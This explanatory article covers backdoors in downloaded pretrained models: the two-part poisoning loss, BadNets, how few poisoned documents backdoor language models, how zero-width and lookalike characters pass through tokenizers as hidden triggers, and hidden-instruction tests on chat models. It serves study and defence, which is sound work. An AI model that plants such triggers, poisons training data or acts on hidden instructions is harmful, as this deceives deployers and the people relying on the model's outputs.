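# Backdoor triggers in publicly hosted pretrained models, including zero-width Unicode triggers

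## What is a backdoored model, and how does it reach its users?

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model with a hidden behaviour that someone planted on purpose. It works as advertised on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, it does what the attacker chose. Backdoors matter because many organisations build on models they did not make. Most of these organisations cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, so they download a pretrained model, which someone else has already trained on general data, and adapt it. They usually find it on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, cite Meta's count of more than a billion downloads for its Llama family by March 2025. They add that anyone who has downloaded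 such a model can modify it with little outside oversight.

### A shop downloads a classifier

Suppose an online shop wants to separate genuine customer reviews from spam. Its staff find a text classifier on a model hub, with a respectable accuracy figure on its page. Most of what they download is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Pretraining, the long initial training on general text, set nearly all of these weights. The download also includes a tokenizer, a program that splits each review into numbered units called tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The model computes on the token numbers, not on the letters a person sees on a screen.

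The shop then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a few thousand of the shop's own labelled reviews. It can either update all the weights or leave the downloaded weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small add-on weight file that alters the model's computation. Both methods count as clean fine-tuning here because none of the shop's reviews contains a trigger. The staff test the model on reviews they held back from training, find the results satisfactory, and deploy it.

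Now suppose the download had a backdoor. The trigger might be an odd word, a phrase, or a zero-width character, which is stored in the text but takes up no visible space. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present, which in this case is to label the review "genuine". A spammer who knows the trigger can add it to each fake review to get past the filter, which still catches fake reviews that don't contain it.

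Three figures describe how well the attack works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If the model labels 190 of 200 triggered spam reviews "genuine", the ASR is 95%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Persistence is the ASR after clean fine-tuning divided by the ASR before it. If the model labels only 38 of those 200 reviews "genuine" after the shop fine-tunes it, the ASR has fallen to 19% and persistence is 0.2.

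A spam filter without a backdoor that misses 8% of all spam would still show an ASR of about 8%, so an ASR means little without a clean model for comparison. Similarly, a persistence of 0.9 is not alarming if the ASR was only 10% to begin with. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a working backdoor in small language models, with an ASR near 1.00 and clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88. The payload was a behavior rather than a label. When the prompt contained the trigger, the model agreed with whatever wrong answer the user had suggested.

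### Two aims in one loss

The attacker wants correct answers on clean inputs and the payload on triggered ones. Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones, and the attacker can put both aims into a single loss:

L = L_clean + L_backdoor

L_clean is the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over ordinary reviews, where f(x) is the model's output on a review x, y is the review's true label, and ℓ is the penalty on a single output. L_backdoor is the average of ℓ(f(x + t), c) over reviews to which the attacker has added the trigger t, where c is the label the attacker wants. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss in this form and labels its parts "normal task" and "backdoor task".

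Both parts of the loss can be small at once, provided the model can tell a triggered review from an untriggered one. A common penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the wanted label. Before the attack, a spam review with the trigger gets a probability of, say, 0.02 for "genuine", so the backdoor penalty is about 3.9. The attacker's training raises that probability to 0.98, which reduces the penalty to about 0.02. Without the trigger, the same review can keep its probability of 0.98 for "spam", so its penalty in L_clean stays at about 0.02.

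Minimising L_clean also gets the model accepted. An attacker who minimised L_backdoor alone might end up with a classifier that calls every review genuine, which the shop would quickly reject. When the shop tests the model on reviews it held back, it is in effect estimating L_clean. It cannot estimate L_backdoor because it does not know t.

### BadNets

The idea dates from 2017 and was first applied to images rather than text. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described a user who gets a neural network from a trainer, either by paying the trainer to train it or by downloading the trainer's finished model from an online repository and adapting it, as the shop does. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls BadNets the first backdoor poisoning attack, but notes that another group introduced a similar attack at about the same time.

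Much later work uses the same threat model, meaning the same assumptions about what each side knows and can do. The trainer may alter the training data, change the training procedure or set weights by hand, but cannot change the architecture the user asked for or see the data on which the user will test the model. The user rejects any model whose accuracy on those data falls below a target. In the shop's case, the attacker must also be able to get the trigger into an input later, which is easy on a site that publishes reviews from strangers.

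Gu and colleagues showed that an attacker can backdoor a network by changing only its weights. Adding a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first one's answer would have the same effect, but the fixed architecture rules this out. On handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in a corner as the trigger, the backdoored network's error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor. In a version of the attack that changed each digit's label to the next digit up, the backdoored network gave the attacker's label for more than 99% of images with the trigger. On US traffic signs, a sticker the size of a Post-it note made the network read more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 87.1% to 90.2%, depending on the sticker, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor.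 The researchers also put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Their last experiment is the closest to the shop's situation. They took a backdoored model for US signs and retrained it on clean images of Swedish ones. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A model without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor therefore partly survived, but the retraining replaced only the network's final layers and left the earlier ones as the attacker had made them. It would probably be harder for the backdoor to survive if a shop fine-tuned every weight.

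### The ways in

The most direct way is for the publisher to plant the backdoor, train on the two-part loss and upload the model under its own name. NIST lists such maliciously built pretrained models among the supply-chain attacks on generative AI. The usual integrity check is a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, which the shop can use to confirm that its copy matches what the publisher released. As cyber-security agencies of eight countries point out in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance hosted by New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, such verification does not cover changes made before publication.

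Rachapudi and colleagues describe how an attacker without a reputation can exploit someone else's by downloading a clean model from Hugging Face, adding a backdoor, and uploading the altered copy. The attacker does not have to pretrain a model and keeps the original's accuracy. Users could detect the change by comparing the file's checksum with the original publisher's, but they may not check. When Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular repository of pretrained models, they found 22 entries with no checksum. For one well-known model, the listed checksum did not match the file. That model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspected that its publisher had updated the file and forgotten to update the checksum, but tampering would have produced the same mismatch.

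An attacker can also plant a backdoor by supplying only an adapter. Suppose the shop downloads a well-known base model from its real publisher, verifies it, and then adds a stranger's adapter that promises better results on retail reviews. If the adapter is poisoned, the combined model has a backdoor even though the base model is clean and its checksum is correct, because the adapter's weights take part in every computation. Researchers already build many poisoned adapters to test detectors. Khilar cites one detection method that needs 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

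Finally, an attacker may poison the training data without ever touching the model. Pretraining text comes largely from the public web, where anyone can write, so an honest publisher can collect poisoned documents along with everything else. Neither the publisher nor the shop then knows there is anything to look for.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

For years researchers measured this last threat by the percentage of training data an attacker would need to poison. If that percentage stays fixed at, say, 0.1%, the attack becomes less practical as models grow, because 0.1% of a huge corpus is a huge amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage does stay fixed. The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the work.

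They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger ones were trained on far more clean text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of data, and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in all. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish when it encountered the trigger. The team compared the perplexity of outputs with and without the trigger on 300 held-out passages. Perplexity is high when the tokens of a text are hard to predict, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

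The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. It worked on the 13-billion-parameter model even though that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one. The 250 documents came to roughly 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data.

The pattern also held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the ASR. If the shop buys its labelled reviews from a contractor, its own fine-tuning can also introduce a backdoor that wasn't in the downloaded model.

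Gibberish is about the simplest payload, and Anthropic cautions in its own account of the work that nobody yet knew whether the same number of poisoned documents would be enough for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, which turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, put the models through clean post-training, and found that the largest would still run an attacker's command. When the trigger was a set of ordinary-looking file paths, the model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When it was a rare but visible string of punctuation, the figure was 10.5%. The attack success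 rate was low straight after pretraining and rose when clean post-training taught the model its chat format, so persistence, measured as the ratio of the rate after post-training to the rate before it, can exceed 1.

These results took about 100 million poisoned tokens, or 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion, which is far more than 250 documents. The largest model still had an ASR above zero at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the dose in the 2025 study. But an ASR above zero is a much weaker result than 92.7%, and 250 documents can't be assumed to be enough for every backdoor.

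An attacker who writes 250 poisoned documents still has to get them into a developer's training data. Anthropic itself notes that attackers were already limited more by access to the data than by the number of documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text posted in public comment sections would get in. Of some 182,000 web pages in a recent crawl, 3.4% had comments. In simulated tests, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of plain text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to select training text. Together, these rates imply that an attacker would succeed on about 0.13% of pages and would have to try roughly 190,000 to land 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Their estimate may overstate the attacker's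 chances, since it assumes that a stranger could post on every page with comments. They also found that when developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it, the rewriting removes poison of the gibberish kind, which is the kind for which 250 documents were enough.

### What a backdoor is not

An adversarial example also makes a model misclassify, but nobody has tampered with the model. The attacker searches for a small change to an input that causes the error, and can use only changes that already work on that model. Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in non-malicious models. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger first and trains the model to respond to it.

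Prompt injection also doesn't change the weights. It works on language models that follow instructions. The attacker hides a command in a web page or an email, and the model acts on it because, as NIST explains, instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. The shop's classifier only outputs a label, so it has no instructions to hijack, but it can have a backdoor.

Malware inside a model file is ordinary malicious code that runs on the shop's computer, typically when someone loads the model. The eight-country guidance reports that such files keep appearing on sharing platforms, and recommends file formats that store only weights and cannot execute code. These formats don't protect against a backdoor, because it consists of weights.

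## How does a character that nobody can see reach the model?

A zero-width character reaches the model as part of the text around it. If someone pastes one into a review on a shop's website, the site stores it along with the letters, and the tokenizer receives the stored text. People do not see the character because computers store and display text in separate steps.

### Storing text and drawing it

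Unicode, the standard that almost all software uses for text, gives every character a number called a code point. The code point of "g" is U+0067 in hexadecimal (base 16). An encoding turns code points into bytes for storage. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, uses one byte for each of the 128 characters in the older ASCII standard, which include the basic Latin letters, digits and common punctuation. It uses two to four bytes for any other character.

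A rendering engine displays text by reading its code points and picking shapes for them from a font. Some code points have no shape. *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Standard, describes a group of these called layout controls, which affect how software breaks lines or joins letters. One of them, U+200B, the zero width space, marks a possible word or line break in languages such as Thai, Khmer and Japanese, which do not put visible spaces between words.

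Two others, the zero width non-joiner (U+200C) and the zero width joiner (U+200D), are requests for the rendering engine to connect neighbouring characters less or more, respectively, than it otherwise would. Persian letters normally join, and the non-joiner keeps them apart where the spelling requires it. In Indic scripts, the two characters select between forms of a consonant. The joiner also combines emoji, so a woman, a joiner and a laptop appear as one picture of a woman at a computer.

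Deleting these characters can change what a text means. In a web-standards discussion, the contributor ebraminio (2016) gave the example of a Persian word that means "bodies" with a non-joiner and "lonely" without it.

### One word stored in two ways

Suppose two reviewers both write "great", but the second one's word has a U+200B between the "e" and the "a". Both look the same on the page. In storage they differ:

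| | Characters | UTF-8 bytes (hexadecimal) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | g, r, e, a, t | 67 72 65 61 74 |
| With U+200B | g, r, e, U+200B, a, t | 67 72 65 E2 80 8B 61 74 |

The three extra bytes come from how UTF-8 encodes code points of this size. Hexadecimal 200B is 0010 0000 0000 1011 in binary. UTF-8 splits these sixteen digits into groups of four, six and six, and puts the fixed prefixes 1110, 10 and 10 in front of them. The resulting bytes are 11100010, 10000000 and 10001011, or E2, 80 and 8B in hexadecimal.

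A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, which is a list of strings with a number for each. As Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, explain, the model uses each number to look up a list of numbers in its embedding table. That list is the token's embedding row, and the model learns about the text only through these rows. Most English vocabularies probably have an entry for "great", so the plain word becomes one token. The altered word does not match that entry, and one of three things usually happens to the hidden character:

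- The software deletes it before tokenizing, and the model receives the same tokens for both reviews.
- The tokenizer substitutes an "unknown" token, a single stand-in for anything outside the vocabulary. It may replace just the character or the whole word.
- The tokenizer keeps the character as one or more tokens of its own.

If the software deletes the character, a backdoor that depends on it cannot work. In the other two cases, the model receives something a person reading the review would not notice.

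### BERT's clean-up step

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018 and that developers have since adapted into many text classifiers. A clean-up step runs before its tokenizer, WordPiece. In the code that Google (2018) published, this step deletes characters in two Unicode categories, except for tabs and line breaks, which it turns into spaces. One category is "control", which holds 65 codes inherited from older standards, and the other is "format", which includes U+200B. The clean-up therefore turns the altered "great" back into plain "great".

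WordPiece then splits each word into pieces from its vocabulary. It takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the remainder. Google's example is "unaffable", which becomes "un", "aff" and "able". If nothing in the vocabulary matches at some point, the code discards the pieces it has found and replaces the whole word with the unknown token. So if a zero-width character in "great" got past the clean-up, the model would normally receive the unknown token instead of the word.

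Whether an invisible character reaches the model depends on the software that runs it, even when the weights are the same. Hugging Face's tokenizer library (docs.rs, *tokenizers 0.22.2*) deletes format characters from BERT's input by default. Microsoft's .NET version (*BertNormalizer.cs*) removes control characters but not format characters, so U+200B stays in the text. Unless a later step removes it, WordPiece will then turn the word containing it into the unknown token.

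### Why BadNL found something different

In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) tested several kinds of trigger in text models, including invisible ones. They listed 24 zero-width characters and wrote that inserting one into a word makes the tokenizer treat the whole word as unknown. This is easy to explain for two of their sentiment classifiers, which were LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads a text in sequence. A vocabulary of whole words will not have an entry for "great" with a hidden character inside it. For their third classifier, BERT, the statement seems to contradict Google's code.

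Their results show that the trigger did reach BERT. They report an ASR of 100% on movie-review sentences with five possible labels, with little change in clean accuracy. If the clean-up had deleted the trigger, BERT would have received the same tokens with and without it, and would have given both versions of a sentence the same label. To reach an ASR of 100%, BERT would then have had to give the attacker's label to every test sentence, even those without the trigger, and its clean accuracy would have collapsed.

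Chen and colleagues do not say how they handled the clean-up. The BERT tokenizer that Hugging Face (2018) distributed at the time ran it by default but let users turn it off. They may have turned it off, which would send the raw text straight to WordPiece and produce the unknown tokens they describe. They may instead have used their own preprocessing. Their statement can therefore be true of their experiment without being true of BERT as most people run it.

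If the shop's classifier is a BERT model with the standard text clean-up, a zero-width trigger will not reach it. Google describes this step in its code as removing invalid characters and tidying spaces, so any protection against backdoors is a side effect. That protection is also only as reliable as the tokenizer settings, which often come in the same download as the weights. The shop can check its tokenizer by running a word through it with and without U+200B and comparing the token numbers.

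### SentencePiece and Unicode normalisation

SentencePiece, another widely used tokenizer, normalises text before splitting it, which means rewriting different versions of the same text in one standard way. For example, the letter "é" can be a single code point or an "e" followed by a combining accent. Unicode defines four normalisation forms for such cases. NFC uses the single code point where possible, while NFD uses the separate parts. NFKC and NFKD do the same, but also replace what the Unicode Consortium calls compatibility characters. Hugging Face's *Normalizers* shows both forms turning the single-character ligature "ﬁ" into the letters "f" and "i".

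None of the four Unicode normalization forms removes U+200B, because Unicode defines no equivalent to replace it with. Applying NFKC to incoming reviews therefore leaves the zero-width characters in place, though a developer may think it has cleaned the text.

According to SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule*, the default rule adds some handling of spaces to NFKC. Hugging Face's equivalent of this extra step, in the code in docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.23.1*, replaces every character from U+200B to U+200F with an ordinary space. In this fourth possible outcome, the hidden character disappears but splits the word, so the model receives tokens for "gre" and "at". An attacker could still train a model to react to the split, but a customer who typed "gre at" by mistake would set off the same backdoor. The rule also replaces the Persian non-joiner, so it splits the word for "bodies" in two.

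The publisher of a SentencePiece model can choose a different rule, such as plain NFKC or no normalisation, which leaves U+200B in the text. If the vocabulary includes a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, a feature called byte fallback, the tokeniser can represent the character by its three bytes. Otherwise, it has to use the unknown token. SentencePiece stores the normalisation rule in the model file, so everyone who downloads the model gets the publisher's choice.

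### Byte-level tokenizers

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses a tokenizer that builds tokens from bytes. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the tokenizer covers all 256 byte values, so it never needs an unknown token. It therefore keeps U+200B, encoding it as one to three tokens depending on which byte sequences have been merged in its vocabulary. The altered "great" becomes one or more tokens for "gre", then those for the hidden character, then one or more for "at".

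Many later language models also have byte-level tokenizers. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) describes one designed to replace OpenAI's o200k_base for Indian languages. Its developers tested it on a text with 50 zero-width spaces, and it produced no unknown tokens. Its vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens includes 18 that contain zero-width characters or invisible controls for text direction. The tokenizer does not detect or remove such characters. The developers consider that the job of the application that uses the tokenizer, which in the shop's case is its own website.

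*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) compared a wider range of tokenizers, because its method marks documents with invisible characters. The test placed an invisible character between the letter "A" and the space after it, then counted the extra tokens. Across most of the tokenizers, about 22% of insertions added exactly one token, roughly the same share as for emoji. Some added four, and some added none. When an insertion adds no tokens, the character may still be present, because a tokenizer can merge it with its neighbours.

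The tokenizer of t5-small, a small Google language model, was the only one that ignored any of the characters, and it ignored six. T5 uses SentencePiece, whose default rule probably turned each of the six into a second space next to the existing one, which made no difference.

### The Zero-Width attack of 2021

Hidden characters can also disrupt models that have no backdoor. In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) tested this on 12 commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, without knowing anything about the models behind them. They took 1,094 hateful tweets and hid zero-width characters inside the negative words. One version had a single character in the middle of each negative word, and the other had one between every pair of adjacent letters.

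Eleven of the 12 services gave different results for the altered tweets, and Pajola and Conti judged eight of them strongly affected. The four sentiment analysers, which rate how negative a text is, show how much the services differed. These are the median scores, where a higher number is more negative:

| Company | Original tweets | One hidden character per negative word | One between every two letters |
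|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| IBM | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Two services for detecting abusive language were less affected. The median toxicity score from Google's Perspective fell only from 0.95 to 0.83, even with an invisible character between every two letters. Google Translate was less reliable and turned an altered "I wanna kill you" into the Italian for "I love you". The only sign of tampering was the counter under the text box, which showed 31 characters for a sentence with 16 visible ones.

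Pajola and Conti could not see how the companies processed text, so they also trained their own classifiers on tweets. One network took single characters as input and discarded any that were not in its vocabulary. It misclassified 5.3% of the original negative tweets as positive and 3.7% of the altered ones, so the attack failed. For a similar network that replaced unfamiliar characters with an unknown token, that share rose from 7.6% to 21.3% when there was a hidden character between every two letters. For networks that took whole words as input, it rose from 6–7% to about 37%, whether they discarded unfamiliar words or marked them as unknown, because the negative word was lost either way.

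Pajola and Conti told all four companies about the problem when they submitted the paper, and the services may have changed since. The attack is weaker than a backdoor because it can hide a negative word from a classifier but doesn't let the attacker choose the label. Pajola and Conti suggested that someone with access to the training data could use a rare sequence of zero-width characters as a backdoor trigger, but they did not test this.

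### Whether current models receive invisible text

Companies that offer models only as an online service do not always publish their tokenizers, but outsiders can still test whether hidden characters reach the model. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) tested five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. He asked them 30 trivia questions, each containing an invisible instruction to give a different answer. Some instructions used zero-width characters and others another kind of invisible character. Graves counted a model as complying if its output contained the hidden answer and not the correct one.

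Graves graded 8,308 outputs. When the models could not run code, compliance ranged from 0.1% for the two OpenAI models to 16.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. When they could, it ranged from 1.6% for GPT-4o-mini to 71.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, typically because the model wrote a short program to decode the message.

These averages include tests in which the prompt mentioned the hidden text or explained how to read it. Without hints or code, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With code but no hints, the rate was at most 11%. Graves therefore treats the high rates as a measure of what the models can do when someone points them to the hidden text. The rates don't show that a model will obey any invisible instruction it comes across.

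These results matter for zero-width triggers because they show that the characters reached the models. A model could hardly give the hidden answer so often if the software had deleted the message first. Low compliance is harder to interpret, because a model may receive the characters and not act on them. Both companies have since released newer models, and Graves did not test any models with downloadable weights, which are the kind the shop would use. But a backdoored classifier has a much easier task than the models he tested, which had to decode a message. It only has to tell inputs with the trigger from inputs without it, and the attacker has already trained it to do that.

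## How does a trigger cause a misclassification?

A classifier scores each label and outputs the one with the highest score. A trigger causes a misclassification by adding so much to the score of the attacker's label that the rest of the text can't change the output. The model learns this response because, in the attacker's training data, the trigger predicts that label more reliably than any ordinary word does.

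### One review with and without the trigger

Take a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It converts its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. A hostile review might score 2 for "negative" and −1 for "positive":

p(negative) = e² / (e² + e⁻¹) = 7.39 / 7.76 = 0.95

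Now someone adds the trigger to the review. If the trigger is worth 6 points to "positive", that score rises from −1 to 5, while "negative" stays at 2:

p(positive) = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e²) = 148.4 / 155.8 = 0.95

The complaints in the review count as much as before, but the trigger outweighs them. With two labels, the prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, and the trigger changes a lead of 3 for "negative" into a lead of 3 for "positive".

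A harsher review could still be classified as negative despite this trigger. If the review scores 4 for "negative" and −3 for "positive", the trigger raises "positive" only to 3, which gives it a probability of 27%. But the attacker's training data will probably include harsh reviews too, all with the trigger and the label "positive", so training keeps increasing the number of points the trigger adds. Once it adds 10 points, even the harsher review has a 95% probability of being classified as positive.

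These scores are invented, and a real network combines words in more complicated ways than by adding up points.

### Why training favours the trigger

To plant the backdoor, the attacker copies some of the training reviews, adds the trigger to each copy, and labels every copy "positive", regardless of its content. Suppose the word "boring" appears in 970 clean reviews, all labeled "negative", and in 30 of the attacker's copies. Then only 3% of the reviews containing "boring" are labeled "positive", compared with 100% of those containing the trigger.

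Training turns this difference into scores. With the penalty −ln p, each example pushes up the score of its label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that label. A triggered copy of the hostile review starts with a p of about 0.05 for "positive", so the push is 0.95, close to the maximum. It raises the value of everything in the copy, including "boring". But the 970 clean reviews push "boring" back towards "negative". None of them contains the trigger, so the trigger's value keeps rising until p is close to 1 and the push is close to zero.

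A backdoor trigger works through what researchers call shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. This can happen without an attacker. If all the positive reviews in a dataset came from one website and ended with its copyright notice, a model might learn to look for the notice. With a backdoor, the attacker supplies the shortcut and keeps it out of the clean data.

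If this explanation is right, a common trigger should work less well than a rare one, because clean training texts that contain it will weaken its association with the attacker's label. The BadNL experiments of Chen and colleagues support this. Frequent words generally worked less well as single-word triggers than rare ones, and the model misclassified clean texts that contained the frequent words.

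They found the same pattern with triggers that changed a sentence's grammar. Rewriting a sentence in a very rare tense gave an ASR of 97.3% on Amazon product reviews and nearly 100% on two sets of film reviews. They then tried the much more common present perfect. In the film dataset IMDB, 44% of the reviews contained it, and both the ASR and clean accuracy fell by about 10%. In SST-5, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, only 5.3% of the texts contained it, and the ASR fell by just 0.5%. The two tests also used different models and texts of different lengths, so frequency may not explain the whole difference. Khilar cites a consistent theoretical result that a backdoor must reduce clean accuracy, and that the reduction is larger when clean data resemble the trigger more often.

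### Invisible triggers in BadNL

English reviews hardly ever contain a zero-width character, so it is about as rare as a trigger can be. Chen and colleagues hid such characters, chosen from their list of 24, in a word at the start, middle or end of each text. They trained two LSTM classifiers from scratch on poisoned IMDB and Amazon reviews. For SST-5, they took a pretrained BERT model, the large version with 24 layers, and fine-tuned it on poisoned data. With the trigger at the end of the text, they reported:

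| Dataset | Labels | Model | ASR | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | LSTM | 99.9% | −0.1% |
| Amazon | 5 | LSTM | 99.3% | −0.1% |
| SST-5 | 5 | BERT | 100% | +1.5% |

A gain of this size on SST-5 could easily be chance, and the backdoor probably didn't cause it. The dataset is hard, and BERT's accuracy on it was only about 55% with another trigger.

For these results, Chen and colleagues added a poisoned copy of every training text, so half the training data contained the trigger. A publisher who trains the model can poison this much data, but someone who slips documents into another developer's data cannot. Chen and colleagues therefore also looked for the smallest share of poisoned copies that would still give an ASR of at least 90%. On SST-5, the invisible trigger needed copies of only 3% of the texts, compared with 2% for simple visible triggers, and reached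 an ASR of 98.9% with the same small gain in clean accuracy.

On IMDB they also tried copies of 10% of the texts, and the details of the trigger mattered more. Changing one character in the middle of the review gave an ASR of 71.8%, while the same change at the end gave 100%. Clean accuracy ranged from 82.2% to 88.7% across the versions they tried. The position probably mattered because an LSTM processes the last word just before it classifies the review. BERT processes the whole text at once, and its ASR was 100% in all three positions.

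The attack also worked on a translation model. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an English-to-German model so that the trigger made it add a sentence of the attacker's choice to the translation. With more than 0.6% of the training sentences poisoned, the invisible trigger succeeded over 90% of the time, and the quality of ordinary translations barely changed.

To find out whether readers would notice a change, researchers showed pairs of clean and triggered texts to ten workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers rated the invisible trigger as the best at preserving meaning. By contrast, a program that measures text similarity scored character-level changes as the most disruptive, presumably because its input included the hidden characters or the damaged tokens they produced.

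All of these figures come from poisoned models that Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune on clean data afterwards, so the ASRs apply to a user who deploys the model as downloaded.

### What the classifier responds to

The hidden character turns its word into the unknown token, so Chen and colleagues describe the backdoor as a link between that token and the attacker's label. If that is right, the model cannot distinguish among the 24 characters the attacker could have used, and anything else that produces an unknown token in the same place should have the same effect.

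BERT rarely produces unknown tokens by accident, because its tokenizer splits an unfamiliar English word into known pieces. An LSTM with a whole-word vocabulary is more likely to, since surnames and misspellings would also become unknown tokens. If every unknown token set off the backdoor, clean accuracy should have dropped by more than the observed 0.1%. Either few clean reviews contained unknown words, or the network also learned where in the text the trigger appeared.

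### Lookalike letters

In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) also produced the unknown token, but they used homographs, which are different characters that look alike. People can see these characters but will probably not notice them. For example, the Latin "e" is U+0065, while the Cyrillic letter that looks the same is U+0435. When they swapped a few letters of an English word for such lookalikes, BERT's tokenizer no longer recognised the word and returned the unknown token.

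They tested this on a classifier for abusive comments. Starting from a public collection of about 160,000 online comments, they built a balanced set of 32,450, half of them toxic. They then swapped letters in some of the toxic comments, labelled these "non-toxic", and fine-tuned BERT on the mixture. With poisoned comments making up 3% of the data, the ASR depended on how many letters they swapped and where:

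| Letters swapped | Start of comment | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 68.6% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 98.7% | 96.4% | 94.0% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 96.9% | 95.8% |

Swapping a single letter may have worked less well because BERT's vocabulary contains some foreign letters, so the tokenizer can sometimes still split the word into known pieces. With three letters swapped at the start of the comment, the attack also worked with much less poisoned data, reaching an ASR of 97.9% with 87 poisoned comments, or 0.3% of the data.

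The backdoor did not make the classifier noticeably worse at detecting toxic comments. Li and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that the model rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one. The AUC was 94.8% without a backdoor and 95.3% for the model with 87 poisoned comments in its training data.

Zero-width characters and lookalike letters give BERT the same signal. BERT's standard clean-up step deletes zero-width characters, but a lookalike normally passes through because it is an ordinary letter of another alphabet. The homograph result therefore does not depend on unusual tokenizer settings. However, a spell-checker will flag a word that contains a lookalike.

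Li and colleagues also built triggers with no fixed characters. They had a language model write the second half of a comment, and trained the classifier to label comments with such endings "non-toxic". The attack worked even though the endings were all different and some contained insults. A shortcut can therefore be a property of the whole text, such as how predictable its wording is.

### A backdoor for a task its author never saw

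In all of these attacks, the attacker knew the task and chose the label. Someone who uploads a general pretrained model to a hub doesn't know what task it will be used for or what labels that task will have. One user may train it to detect spam and another to sort news by topic. Two papers from 2021 showed how a backdoor can work in both cases.

The attacker exploits the way users adapt a pretrained model like BERT. For each text, BERT outputs a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the common base version) that represents the whole text. The user adds a small new classifier that turns this vector into label scores, then trains it, usually together with the rest of the model. The label scores for a text x are g(f(x)), where g is the new classifier and f is the pretrained model, the only part the attacker controls.

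Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, trained f to output one fixed vector, v, for any text that contains the trigger t:

f(x + t) ≈ v for every x

The pretrained model gives clean texts their normal vectors, but it gives any text containing the trigger approximately the same vector, v. When the user adds a classifier, g, its output for a triggered text is therefore approximately g(v), whatever else the text contains. The classifier has to assign v to some label, so a triggered text is likely to be misclassified if its correct label is different. Zhang and colleagues call this a neuron-level backdoor attack, or NeuBA.

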